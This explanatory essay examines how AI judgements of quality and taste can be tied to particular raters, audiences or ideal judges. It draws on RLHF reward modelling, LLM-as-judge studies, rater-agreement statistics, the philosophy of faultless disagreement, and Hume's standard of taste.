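# Tying an AI System's Judgements of Quality, Taste and Value to Particular Raters or Audiences

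## What does it mean to tie an AI's judgement to a rater?

AI systems now routinely judge quality. They score short stories, pick the more helpful of two chatbot replies, flag comments as offensive and rank songs. Unlike arithmetic, these tasks have no answer key, so developers collect people's ratings and build a system that predicts how people would rate new items. Before building it, they usually merge several people's ratings of each item into one score and discard the record of who gave which rating. If they keep that record instead, the system can report whose judgement it predicts, whether one person's, a community's or a chosen panel's.

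In an invented example, five people rate the same story from 1 to 5. Three casual readers give it 5, 5 and 4, and two editors give it 2 and 1. The mean is 3.4. Anyone who sees only that number will probably picture a decent, slightly forgettable story, an opinion none of the five holds.

The same ratings support other reports. "Casual readers 4.67, editors 1.5" shows the split and who is on each side of it. It omits the differences within each group and doesn't show that the second figure rests on two people. Someone also has to decide that profession is the division that matters. "60% gave it 4 or more" shows that raters disagreed, but not who disagreed or how strongly, since the other 40% might have given it 3s. Moving the cut-off from 4 to 5 changes the 60% to 40%. Still, a share of raters can serve as a verdict in its own right. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong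 and colleagues, 2021) describes a way of reading content-moderation labels in which a post is somewhat dehumanizing if 60% of raters find it so and very dehumanizing if 90% do.

The pooled mean equals 0.6 × 4.67 + 0.4 × 1.5, the two group averages weighted by each group's share of the readers who happened to take part. If two casual readers and three editors had taken part instead, the mean would have been about 2.8 for the same story and the same group averages. A pooled rating therefore depends on particular raters just as much as the split report does, but it omits who they were.

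Some studies of AI fiction found that readers liked machine-written stories as much as human ones, while others found that they strongly preferred the human ones. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reanalysed five public datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 annotators, and estimated which of 17 measurable features of a text best predicted each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two clusters. One was mostly lay readers, whose preferences depended most on readability and richness of language. The other was mostly experts, for whom thematic development, rhetorical variety and the movement of sentiment mattered more. On this account, the studies conflicted largely because they had asked different people. However, each dataset drew on a single kind of reader, so the experts and lay readers rated different texts, and some of the gap between the clusters may come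 from the texts.

### Raters, audiences and indexed judgements

A rater is a person whose judgement of an item is recorded. The audience is the people the judgement should serve. If a magazine for casual readers hires editors to score its submissions, the editors are the raters and the subscribers are the audience. The example above suggests how poorly the editors' scores could serve the subscribers.

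An indexed judgement is a verdict that states or fixes whose standard it applies, such as "good by the standards of these editors". Indexing makes the two halves of the split report compatible, because one is about casual readers and the other about editors. (If a casual reader and an editor simply call the story good and bad, they seem to contradict each other with neither having made a mistake, which philosophers call faultless disagreement.) A developer can tie a verdict to several sorts of judge:

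- One person. "The second editor would give this a 1" is a prediction, and the second editor can confirm or refute it by reading the story.
- The current user. The words "you would like this" stay the same while the standard changes with whoever is reading them.
- A group, such as editors or the subscribers to a magazine. This needs a rule for who belongs and a way of summarising the members' views.
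- A composed panel, in which somebody chooses the seats and how much each one counts. A panel with one seat for the casual readers' average and one for the editors' gives the story about 3.1, from the same five ratings that gave 3.4.
- An idealised judge, say a reader with wide experience, plenty of time and no grudge against the author. No such person has rated anything, so a prediction about this judge has no ratings to check it against directly.

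Whose judgement a rating reflects depends largely on the question that raters answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to settle how a system should behave. The wording of the question favours one role or another. Raters who are asked which reply best fits company policy have to apply the company's standard, whereas raters who are asked whether most people would find a reply offensive have to report on others. Such a report can differ from the rater's own taste, as when a casual reader who loved a story truthfully says that most editors would hate it.

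Guidelines for raters also affect whose standard a label reflects. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, which give raters one meaning of a term like "safe" to apply, from descriptive ones, which leave the meaning to each rater. For its LaMDA chatbot, Google told raters what counted as safe, based on its own published AI principles. The research group LMSYS, on a public site where visitors compare chatbots, asked only which answer was better. Although both sets of judgements are stored simply as labels, Google's reflect its own standard as hired raters understood it, while those from LMSYS reflect a mixture of the visitors' standards.

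### Where the rater's identity drops out

The best-known way to use ratings to shape a language model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, sets out the standard version. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs of a better and a worse response. It then trained a reward model on these pairs, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the reward model scored new responses from the language model, and training made high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

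*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now only one part of this stage, which also includes training on problems whose answers a program can check. But the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

The reward model usually rests on a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a positive strength p and assumes that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e raised to a score r, divide top and bottom by the first term, and the result is

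P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference counts. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, accordingly warns against taking a reward model for an absolute measuring device. To fit the scores, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons they have collected.

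The formula includes the two responses but not the person who compared them, and the data usually leaves that person out too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes the usual record as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response.

Suppose the five readers compare their story, A, with a second story, B. The three casual readers prefer A and the two editors prefer B, so the dataset gains three records with A as the winner and two with B. With nothing else to constrain it, the best fit makes the predicted probability equal the observed share, so σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6 and the difference in scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If instead every reader were torn and picked A six times out of ten, the records and scores would be the same on average. The scores therefore don't show whether readers are split into two settled groups or are all undecided. Because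 A has the higher score, the last stage of training pushes the language model towards stories like A for every user, including the editors.

The loss can happen even earlier, because Coyne's outline of the pipeline includes a step in which developers combine several raters' answers before fitting anything, for instance by majority vote. The five records then become one, "A wins", and even the 60% is lost. In the InstructGPT project most comparisons had only one rater, to save money, so the single record for A and B would have depended on which of the five readers got the task. That matters because raters often disagreed. The project's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), also reported about 73% agreement in its training data, on choices where random labelling would give 50%.

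OpenAI's researchers name the people whose preferences they captured: roughly 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia; the researchers themselves, who wrote the instructions; and the customers whose prompts they used. The contractors had not written those prompts and could not see the setting in which customers would use the replies, so the raters and the audience were different people. One remedy the paper proposes is to train models that can take on the preferences of a particular group. Newer methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs do not restore the missing information, because they start from the same kind of record.

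### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models as raters instead. An LLM judge is a large language model that applies a given set of criteria to another model's output. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier findings that strong judges have matched human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat, but that the order of the candidates can affect their judgements and they tend to favour their own text. Developers also use LLM judges to produce preference data, in which case the original rater is a model.

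A widely copied prompt, which Lambert reprints, tells the model to "act as an impartial judge" and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It doesn't specify how to weigh depth against accuracy, so an editor and a casual reader could both follow it exactly and prefer different responses.

LLM judges often agree on which response has more of a given quality but seem to weigh the qualities differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given attribute (excluding two judges that were strongly swayed by the order of presentation). In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second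 plan more specific, and all 18 whose answers held steady when the order changed found the first more insightful, so it seems they disagreed about how much each quality should count. *JudgeProfile* estimated these priorities and found them stable within a judge but different between judges. One Google model, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Judges who picked different winners agreed less often on whether a final answer was correct, only 66% of the time. Even an "impartial" verdict applies a particular weighting, and readers can't tell which one from the prompt.

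Sometimes the unstated standard is one that many models share. In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of songs or silent music videos by the same K-pop girl group, and did this for 14 groups. The models saw no titles or popularity figures. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. For the videos, W across 28 model configurations was between 0.47 and 0.77, depending on the group. For the songs, W across six configurations was only 0.14 to 0.43, and six random rankings would average about 0.17.

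The models agreed too strongly on the videos for chance to explain it. Some of the agreement comes from similarity between the models, since the 28 configurations come from five families, two of them versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and many differ only in size. But rankings also correlated across families. The prompt must explain some of the rest, because it told every model to act as an experienced critic and long-time fan, in effect an idealised judge, and listed what to look for, from choreography to editing. Overlapping training data may also contribute, as may real differences in how well the videos are made. The study does not separate these sources, and it has no human ratings for comparison, only YouTube view counts for three of the groups, so nobody can yet say whose taste the models' verdicts reflect.

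### Two measures

Research on indexed judgements relies on two measures. One is mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between a system's predictions and people's actual ratings. A system that predicts 3.4 for all five readers misses by 1.6, 1.6, 0.6, 1.4 and 2.4, a mean absolute error of 1.52 on a five-point scale. A system that predicts 4.67 for the casual readers and 1.5 for the editors has an error of 0.47. A fair test would use ratings that the system had not already been given. The first system's error would be zero if it were scored against the average of the five ratings. Resnick and colleagues therefore recommend that, for judgements with no objective right answer, a system be scored against each rater separately and the scores averaged, instead of being scored against the raters' average.

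Krippendorff's alpha measures how far raters agree with one another, after allowing for chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement between ratings of the same item to the disagreement expected between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. Perfect agreement gives 1. Alpha is 0 if two ratings of the same item are no closer, on average, than two ratings of different items, and it can fall below 0 when raters systematically disagree. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, computed alpha for datasets that researchers use to test LLM judges on programming work. It was 0.23 for nine students rating the readability of code, and between 0.50 and 0.75 for raters of short code summaries, depending on which quality they were rating.

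A single alpha for a whole dataset can mislead, because it blends items that raters agree on with items that divide them. It also doesn't show whether raters were careless or were careful but had opposed tastes. If editors reliably dislike what casual readers love, alpha drops just as it would if everyone had clicked at random. Coyne argues that the measure suits projects in which raters aim at a single standard, but not those in which they represent a population's differing views. Distinguishing carelessness from opposed tastes requires tracking each rater's scores across items. The public data for the code summaries don't allow this, because they list three scores for each summary without recording which of the nine annotators gave them.

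## When two people disagree about taste, can both be right?

The casual reader and the editor who call the same story good and bad are a case of faultless disagreement, which philosophers of language usually discuss with examples about food. Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, imagines John saying that the chili is tasty and Mary answering, "No, the chili is not tasty." Three things seem true of this exchange:

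- Mary contradicts John.
- Neither of them is mistaken, since both have tried the chili and know whether they like it.
- When two people contradict each other, at least one of them is mistaken.

The three claims can't all be true. If John had said that the chili contained pork and Mary had denied it, nobody would insist that both were right, since the recipe would settle it. When they disagree about whether the chili is tasty, it is less clear which claim to give up, and the choice affects what users can take an AI system to mean when it calls something good.

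### "Tasty to me"

Contextualists deny that John and Mary contradict each other. They hold that "tasty" is short for something longer, and that the context in which someone speaks supplies the rest, much as it determines who "I" refers to. On this view, John's remark means that the chili is tasty to John, Mary's means that it is not tasty to Mary, and both can be true.

Lasersohn objects that this view can't explain why Mary's "no" makes sense. If John says "I'm a doctor" and Mary replies "No, I'm not a doctor!", her reply is bizarre, because each sentence is about its own speaker. On this view, her reply about the chili should sound just as bizarre, but it sounds normal. A similar problem arises when a bystander reports that John thinks roller coasters are fun and Mary thinks they are not. The report describes opposed beliefs, but roller coasters can be both "fun for John" and "not fun for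 Mary".

If the hidden reference is to a group, some disagreements about taste are hard to explain. Suppose John says a roller coaster ride is fun, Mary says it isn't, and both mean fun for the two of them. If something is fun for a group only when every member enjoys it, Mary can refute John, since she knows she isn't enjoying herself. But if Mary speaks first and John answers, "Oh, yes it is!", he would have to be claiming to know her feelings better than she does. His answer makes sense if only most members have to enjoy the ride, but then they are disagreeing about the majority view, and Lasersohn is sure that John couldn't win Mary over by showing her a survey. Widening the group to people in general doesn't help either, because a man happily cataloguing his paper clips can say "This is fun, but most people would hate it" without contradicting himself.

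Glanzberg (2007), in *Context, Content, and Relativism*, defends contextualism by comparing "tasty" with "tall". Someone can count as tall among jockeys and not among basketball players, because the cut-off moves with the conversation. "Tasty" has a movable cut-off too, along with a scale that depends on whose experience is in question. On his analysis, "The chili is tasty" means

tasty_E(chili) > s,

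where E is the group whose experience counts, tasty_E(chili) is how good the chili tastes on a scale built from that group, and s is the cut-off. One sign that the group belongs to the meaning is that speakers can name it, as in "tasty to everyone on the west coast", whereas "John is tall to me" is hardly English. (Glanzberg (2022), in *Judges, Experiencers, and Taste*, reviews further arguments for this sometimes hidden element.)

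John and Mary contradict each other as long as E, the scale and s stay the same from one remark to the next, as they usually do in ordinary conversation. If the two are musing about food in separate rooms, each may have only their own palate in mind, and then they may not disagree. They also don't disagree if John praises a decent chili, the pair then eat the best sushi in the world, and Mary afterwards says that the chili isn't tasty, because the cut-off has risen by then.

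In Glanzberg's account, how several people's enjoyment combines into one scale depends on the conversation. The group's value might be the lowest among its members, the highest, the average or that of a typical member. The choice can change the verdict. For the five readers who gave a story 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1, with a cut-off of 3, the story is good by the highest rating (5) and by the average (3.4), but not by the lowest (1).

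This restores the contradiction, but it also means that John or Mary is wrong, because once the conversation has settled the group, the scale and the cut-off, the chili either meets the cut-off or doesn't. Glanzberg accepts that, and is inclined to reject faultless disagreement as absurd. His reply also seems to answer only part of the survey objection. It explains why the disagreement needn't be about a majority. But if the scale comes from the members' experiences, enough information about those experiences would still show who is right, and John and Mary don't seem to be arguing about that. Capraru, in *Objective Truth in Matters of Taste*, tries to keep more of the original intuition within contextualism, and treats a disagreement as faultless when each person seems equally far from the objective truth.

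If contextualists are right, "This story is good" is incomplete unless the context supplies whose taste is meant and what cut-off counts as good. When a friend says it, listeners can usually work out both. When the sentence comes from an AI system that learned from unknown raters, they can't, and different users will fill the gaps differently. The remedy is to state both, as in "Most casual readers would give this 4 or more." The speaker doesn't have to belong to the group. In Glanzberg's example, an adult offers a child "some tasty hot dog" that the adult can't stand, and the meaning is clear because the child is present.

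A more drastic proposal is that "This is fun" states nothing and only expresses a feeling, as "Whee!" does, so nobody has said anything that could be wrong. But Lasersohn points out that "That's not true!" is a normal reply to "This is fun!" and a very strange one to "Whee!" People also reason with such sentences, as in "If there is a loop, the ride is fun; there is a loop; so the ride is fun." Buekens (2009), in *Relativism, Assertion and Disagreement in Matters of Taste*, argues more moderately that contextualists neglect what assertions about taste express, and denies that faultless disagreement exists. If praise partly expresses a feeling, "Lovely story!" from a chatbot suggests that the chatbot has such a feeling, while a forecast of readers' ratings does not.

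### One claim, true for some judges and false for others

Relativists accept that Mary contradicts John and that neither is mistaken, so they give up the assumption that when two people contradict each other, one of them must be wrong. In Lasersohn's version, "The chili is tasty" has the same content whoever says it, but that content is true or false only relative to a world, a time and a judge, who is the person whose taste counts. In the same world and at the same time, it may be true relative to John and false relative to Mary. Two contents contradict each other if no combination of world, time and judge makes both true. John's and Mary's claims therefore contradict each other, even though each is true relative to the person who made it.

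Adding "for" and a name fixes the judge. Suppose that "good" works like "tasty", and that a story is good for anyone who rates it 4 or more. The five readers' ratings then give:

| Sentence | Judged by a casual reader | Judged by an editor |
|---|---|---|
| "The story is good" | true | false |
| "The story is not good" | false | true |
| "The story is good for the second editor" | false | false |

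Lasersohn concentrates on "fun" and "tasty", and leaves open whether "good" and "beautiful" behave the same way. He concedes that John and Mary's dispute isn't about any fact. In his view, they disagree only in the sense that no single perspective can include both of their claims.

Glanzberg worries that this style of argument would add endlessly to the list of things truth is relative to, which already includes world, time and judge. Two people can also disagree over whether a woman who has just won a million dollars is rich, and the philosopher Mark Richard concluded from such cases that the truth of "rich" is relative too. But people argue in much the same way over which philosophers someone meant by "every philosopher is smart", so the same reasoning would add another item to the list for that sentence.

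On Lasersohn's theory, the facts of a conversation don't pick out one correct judge, so he needs to explain how people choose one. Normally they take an autocentric stance, assessing any remark about taste, whoever made it, by their own taste. Sometimes they take an exocentric stance and go by another person's. When Mary asks how their two-year-old, Bill, liked the rides, John answers that the merry-go-round was fun and the water slide a bit too frightening. His answer about the merry-go-round is true if Bill enjoyed it. If John wants Mary to come bowling and says "Come on! It'll be fun!", he is predicting that she will enjoy it. If he says "Bowling is fun", he is expressing his own taste, which is at best evidence about hers. People can also take an acentric stance, choosing no judge, and from that stance the sentence about the chili has no truth value.

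People normally assess autocentrically, taking themselves as the judge, so the writer of "This story is good" can't control which judge readers apply. The casual readers in the table will find the sentence true and the editors will find it false, even if the developers meant it exocentrically, as a report of casual readers' taste.

MacFarlane (2006), in *Comments on Lasersohn*, argues that two people can assert contradictory contents without disagreeing. Suppose Abe says at 8 am that the sun is up, and Ben says at 11 pm that it is not. If a content can be true at one time and false at another, Ben has denied exactly what Abe asserted. But they don't disagree, because their remarks concern different times. If the speaker's taste always decided whether a remark was true, John and Mary would be in the same position. They disagree only if truth varies with the person assessing the remark, so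 that what John said is true by John's taste and false by Mary's. Lasersohn's autocentric stance already allows for this, but MacFarlane proposes building it into the definition of truth, with one context for the speaker and another for the assessor.

MacFarlane also doubts that anyone needs the exocentric stance. If John had simply said that the merry-go-round was fun, a bystander who hates merry-go-rounds could tell him he was wrong, and John could fairly reply that he meant fun for Bill. MacFarlane concludes that John meant "for Bill" all along and relied on his listeners to see it, which was obvious from Mary's question. A score beside a story on a website usually doesn't follow such a question. Whichever philosopher is right about Bill, the safer wording for the website is "good for casual readers", because an editor can accept that without liking the story.

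Stojanovic (2007), in *Talking about Taste*, argues that contextualism and relativism are little more than notational variants. Given the same sentence and the same judge, both theories predict the same truth value. Contextualists treat the judge as part of what the sentence says, while relativists treat the judge as part of the circumstances against which one checks the sentence. She also argues that disagreement is never faultless, because either one party is wrong or both are right and have misunderstood each other.

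Lasersohn replied in 2008 that translating one theory into the other changes what the sentence says. Pérez-Navarro's *No matter who* (2021) defends a further difference. For a contextualist, the context in which John speaks fixes whether his remark is true, while for a relativist the same remark can be true from one context of assessment and false from another.

A programmer could write what the theories agree on as a function that takes a story and a judge and returns a verdict. The theories disagree about whether the judge is set when the system issues the verdict or when somebody later assesses it. The difference matters when a system calls a story "good" without naming a judge, and that verdict stays on a web page for years and reaches people with very different tastes. If the system names the judge in its verdict, the developer doesn't need to know which theory is correct.

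### Hume's true judges

On the views described so far, nobody's taste counts for more than anyone else's. Lasersohn thinks that a person with a defective tongue who tries the chili and likes it is justified in calling it tasty. Hume takes the opposite view in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), where he remarks that a man with a fever wouldn't insist on his own palate as a test of flavours. Hume agrees that beauty belongs to people's feelings and is not a quality in objects, but he rejects the idea that one person's taste is always as good as another's. He says people would find it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton.

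The two philosophers may be talking about different things. Lasersohn suggests that people who dislike a wine might defer to a connoisseur about its quality, but would rarely call it tasty just because the connoisseur did. "Good" can mean either high quality or tasty, so a system that predicts enjoyment would do better to use the word "enjoyable".

Hume's standard is the joint verdict of true judges, who are rare and have five marks:

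- Good sense: they understand what a work is for and how its parts serve that purpose.
- Delicacy: they notice small ingredients that other people miss.
- Practice: they have long experience of the art in question, and go over an important work more than once.
- Comparison: they know enough better and worse examples to give a new one its proper rank.
- Freedom from prejudice: they set aside friendships and grudges, and judge a work from the position of the audience it addresses.

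Editors who score submissions for a magazine for casual readers would find it hard to be free from prejudice in this sense, because they would have to put themselves in the subscribers' place.

Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a hogshead of wine. Both call it good, except that one detects a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People ridicule them both until the barrel is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. The key proves that both men noticed something real, but not that a trace of leather makes wine worse. To establish that, Hume relies on general rules about what has pleased people in all countries and ages, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* observes that he never offers a clear case of one.

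AI judges can also agree about a reply's qualities but weigh them differently. In the *JudgeProfile* study, language models that picked different winners still mostly agreed on which reply was clearer or more detailed. Hume would count failing to notice a quality as a defect in the judge, but he treats many differences in weighting as blameless. He writes that one person pardons twenty faults for a single elevated passage while another is highly sensitive to blemishes, and that no standard can decide between them. He traces these differences to people's temperaments, which change with age, and to the customs of their time and country. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty without being a bad judge at any of those ages.

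Critics say Hume argues in a circle, defining the best art as what true judges endorse and true judges as the people who endorse the best art. One reply, associated with the philosopher Peter Kivy, is that we can identify true judges by the five marks without referring to their verdicts. Hume similarly says that whether a person has good sense and a delicate imagination is a question of fact. But the problem then returns when we try to identify the judges, because somebody has to decide whether a judge's feelings are delicate enough, or whether the judge has made the right comparisons.

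How serious this problem is seems to depend on which mark of a good judge is being checked. A publisher can count the stories an editor has read, check whether the editor knows the author, and test for delicacy by planting a contradiction in a manuscript to see who spots it. The publisher would find it harder to certify an editor's good sense without already having a view about which stories succeed.

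A system built on Hume's lines would state who its judges are and what qualifies them, and would report the faults they noticed separately from how much those faults bothered them. For example, it might say, "All four editors spotted the plot hole, and two of them loved the story anyway." Its developers could reasonably discount a rater who missed the plot hole, but they would have no grounds for overruling either side when raters disagree because of temperament. How much experts and lay readers differ in practice has to be measured. Scholars also dispute whether Hume's judges are real people or ideal ones who never disagree. A system that claims to give the verdict of ideal judges is extrapolating from real people's ratings and should say so.

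### Reporting a taste without having tasted

Hume expects his judges to examine the work for themselves, and many philosophers extend that demand to anyone who makes an aesthetic judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) traces the idea to Kant, who wrote that a hundred voices praising a poem can't force the innermost agreement of a man who doesn't find it beautiful. Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle, the best-known statement of the idea, holds that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of their objects and, except within very narrow limits, can't pass from one person to another.

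Philosophers who think we shouldn't take other people's word about beauty are called pessimists, and they disagree about why. Some think another person's word can't give us knowledge of beauty, in some versions because it doesn't give us a grasp of the reasons. Robert Hopkins thinks it often can, but that a further norm forbids us to form beliefs that way. C. Thi Nguyen thinks the point of engaging with art is to do the judging ourselves, so relying on someone else's verdict is like a marathon runner taking a taxi to the finish line. Optimists reply that we depend on one another's word for most of what we know, and ask why beauty should be an exception.

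The principle seems to count against a system that praises a story on the strength of other people's ratings. It seems wrong for someone who has never seen Picasso's *Guernica* to say "*Guernica* is harrowing", and adding "but I haven't seen it" makes the problem more obvious. However, "Most critics find *Guernica* harrowing, but I haven't seen it" sounds fine, because the speaker is making a claim about critics, and pessimists don't deny that one can learn what critics think from other people. Simon Blackburn points out that some apparent verdicts are really reports of a consensus. "Cleopatra was the most beautiful woman in the ancient world", for example, makes most sense as a remark about her reputation.

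An indexed judgement about actual people therefore avoids the principle. "The second editor would give this a 1" requires evidence about the second editor, and we don't have to settle whether a language model that has processed the story has in any sense experienced it. But this forecast is not a judgement that the story is bad. A user who concludes from it that the story is bad has taken the step that pessimists object to, and a developer who shortens the forecast to "bad" on the screen encourages every user to do the same.

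Users can still act on the forecast. Most people are more likely to watch a film if a friend praises it, and pessimists generally try to accommodate that habit. The value of such a recommendation depends on whose taste it reports. MacFarlane notes that John's liking licorice gives another person only very weak evidence that licorice is tasty, unless the two have similar tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a critic whose verdicts match one's own has shown only a similar standard of taste, not expertise. Similar taste is enough for predicting what one user will enjoy.

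Attributing a judgement to a particular judge doesn't avoid the pessimist's objection when that judge is an ideal one. If Hume is right that the joint verdict of true judges is the standard of beauty, "True judges would admire this story" amounts to saying that the story is good, and a pessimist can ask whose experience of the story that claim rests on. A pessimist can ask the same about the judgements in the K-pop study, where the prompt told every model to judge as an experienced critic and long-time fan.

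## How much disagreement between raters is error?

When an editor gives a story 1 out of 5 and a casual reader gives it 5, the editor may simply dislike it. But the editor may also have clicked the wrong box, or read the story at the end of a long day. A system that predicts the editor's ratings should learn the dislike and ignore the wrong click, because only the dislike is likely to affect the next rating. Disagreement between raters has at least six sources:

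- Slips. A reader means to enter 4 and enters 1.
- Fatigue. A reader skims the fortieth story of the day and misses the twist.
- Different readings of the question. One reader thinks "Is it good?" asks about the prose, and another thinks it asks whether they enjoyed themselves.
- Leniency. Two readers like a story equally, but one of them never gives a 5.
- Different perceptions. One reader spots a plot hole that another misses.
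- Different priorities. Both readers spot the plot hole, and only one of them minds.

Ratings skewed by slips or fatigue are errors by the rater's own standard. Missing a plot hole is also an error, if the hole is really there. Disagreement that comes from different priorities is a matter of taste. Leniency isn't a mistake, but it is a fact about the rater rather than the story. A misread question is often the fault of whoever wrote it, and clearer wording should help, though perhaps less than we might hope. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement.

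Collecting more ratings doesn't remove or explain the disagreement either, though it does measure the split more precisely. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites earlier work in which the proportion of dissenting labels usually stayed about the same however many people labelled an item.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how annotators read as they chose between two responses. Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the responses at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. The paper takes this switching as a sign of indecision, so some disagreements may be near-ties where neither annotator has a strong preference.

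A rater who seems careless may instead have changed standards. Sudre, Gomez Anson and colleagues (2019), in *Let's agree to disagree*, had six trained raters classify small lesions in brain scans, and trained a model to predict each rater's labels as well as the consensus. The results suggested that two raters were inconsistent. When the researchers asked about their practice, both said they had undergone clinical retraining, which may explain the inconsistency. Leaving these two raters out improved the model's predictions of the consensus, but that doesn't show whether their old standard or their new one was wrong.

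### One right answer, or one for each rater

The classic statistical treatment of rater error comes from medicine, where several doctors may take a history from the same patient and record different things. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, assume that each item has one true label and that raters get it wrong at different rates. Their model describes each rater with a table of the probabilities that they give each label, given each possible true label.

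At the start, nobody knows the true labels or the error rates. The algorithm begins with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and works out how often each rater would be wrong if that guess were correct. It then uses these error rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two possible labels, 1 and 2, where label 1 is the true one for 20% of items. Ann and Bob label an item 1 and Cat labels it 2 (the names are added here). When the true label is 1, the three give these answers with probabilities 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. When it is 2, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.8. Multiplying each set by how common the label is gives

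label 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

label 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768.

The second number is 89% of the total, so the model gives Cat's answer, 2, rather than the majority's answer, 1. Ann and Bob often say 1 by mistake, but Cat rarely says 2 by mistake.

This works well when each item has one true label. With taste, it can treat a consistent minority's preferences as error. Suppose a dataset contains many more casual readers than editors, so the model counts the stories casual readers like as "truly good". If editors' tastes are unrelated to casual readers', the model gives the editors' labels no weight, just as it would if the editors were clicking at random.

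If editors and casual readers have opposite tastes and casual readers dominate the dataset, the model treats an editor's "bad" as evidence that a story is good. Suppose it has learned that an editor calls only 20% of the truly good stories good, and 80% of the truly bad ones. An editor's "bad" then multiplies the odds that a story is good by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. If casual readers are right 90% of the time, a casual reader's "good" multiplies the odds by 9. Starting from even odds, a "good" from one casual reader and a "bad" from each of two editors make the odds 9 × 4 × 4 = 144 to 1, so the model is more than 99% sure that the story is good. Without the editors' ratings, it would have been 90% sure. If editors had dominated the dataset, the model would have treated the casual readers as the ones in error.

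In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) analysed 553 people's ratings of artworks. Most leaned the same way between abstract and figurative art, but 28% leaned the opposite way. Preferences varied continuously between the two sides, so the minority wasn't a separate group. The opposing share was much smaller when a different sample rated the same artworks, so whether a taste looks like an error can depend on whom the researchers recruited.

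The alternative is to assume that each rater has their own true answer. Gordon and colleagues call this the rater's primary label, and define it as the label the person would give most often if they judged the same item attentively and repeatedly, without remembering their earlier answers. An editor who says "bad" is then mistaken only if that editor would usually say "good", regardless of what most other raters say.

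This assumption fails when the question has a correct answer. A radiologist who reliably overlooks one kind of tumour has a stable primary label but is still wrong. Resnick and colleagues contrast radiology, where a tumour is either present or not, with jokes, where humour depends on who is judging. The ratings alone can't show whether the assumption holds, since a stable minority looks the same in the data whether its members are wrong or merely different. Somebody has to decide whether the question has a single answer before choosing the model.

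Agreement doesn't rule out error either. As Passonneau and Carpenter point out, if two people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on the wrong answer for 4% of the items. Difficult items make this worse, because raters tend to get the same ones wrong.

### What repeat ratings show

Suppose many people rate the same set of stories, and the scores for a typical story have a variance of 1.0. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so typical scores lie about a point from the story's average.) Each rating can be written as

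rating = story's average + rater's leniency + rater's taste for this story + passing variation.

Passing variation covers slips, fatigue and anything else that would come out differently another day. If the last three parts are unrelated to one another, their variances add up to the total. In this example they are

1.0 = 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4.

To find the passing variation, researchers ask the same people to rate the same stories again later. A rater's leniency and taste are the same both times, so subtracting one rating from the other cancels them and leaves only the passing variation in the two ratings. If the differences have a variance of 0.8, each rating contributes half of that, so the retest variation is 0.4.

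Researchers can measure leniency without repeat ratings by averaging each rater's scores over many stories. Some raters score higher than others overall, and in this example their averages have a variance of 0.2. The 0.4 left after subtracting both leniency and noise is stable taste for particular stories. Without repeat ratings, a researcher could subtract leniency but couldn't tell how much of the remaining 0.8 was taste and how much was noise.

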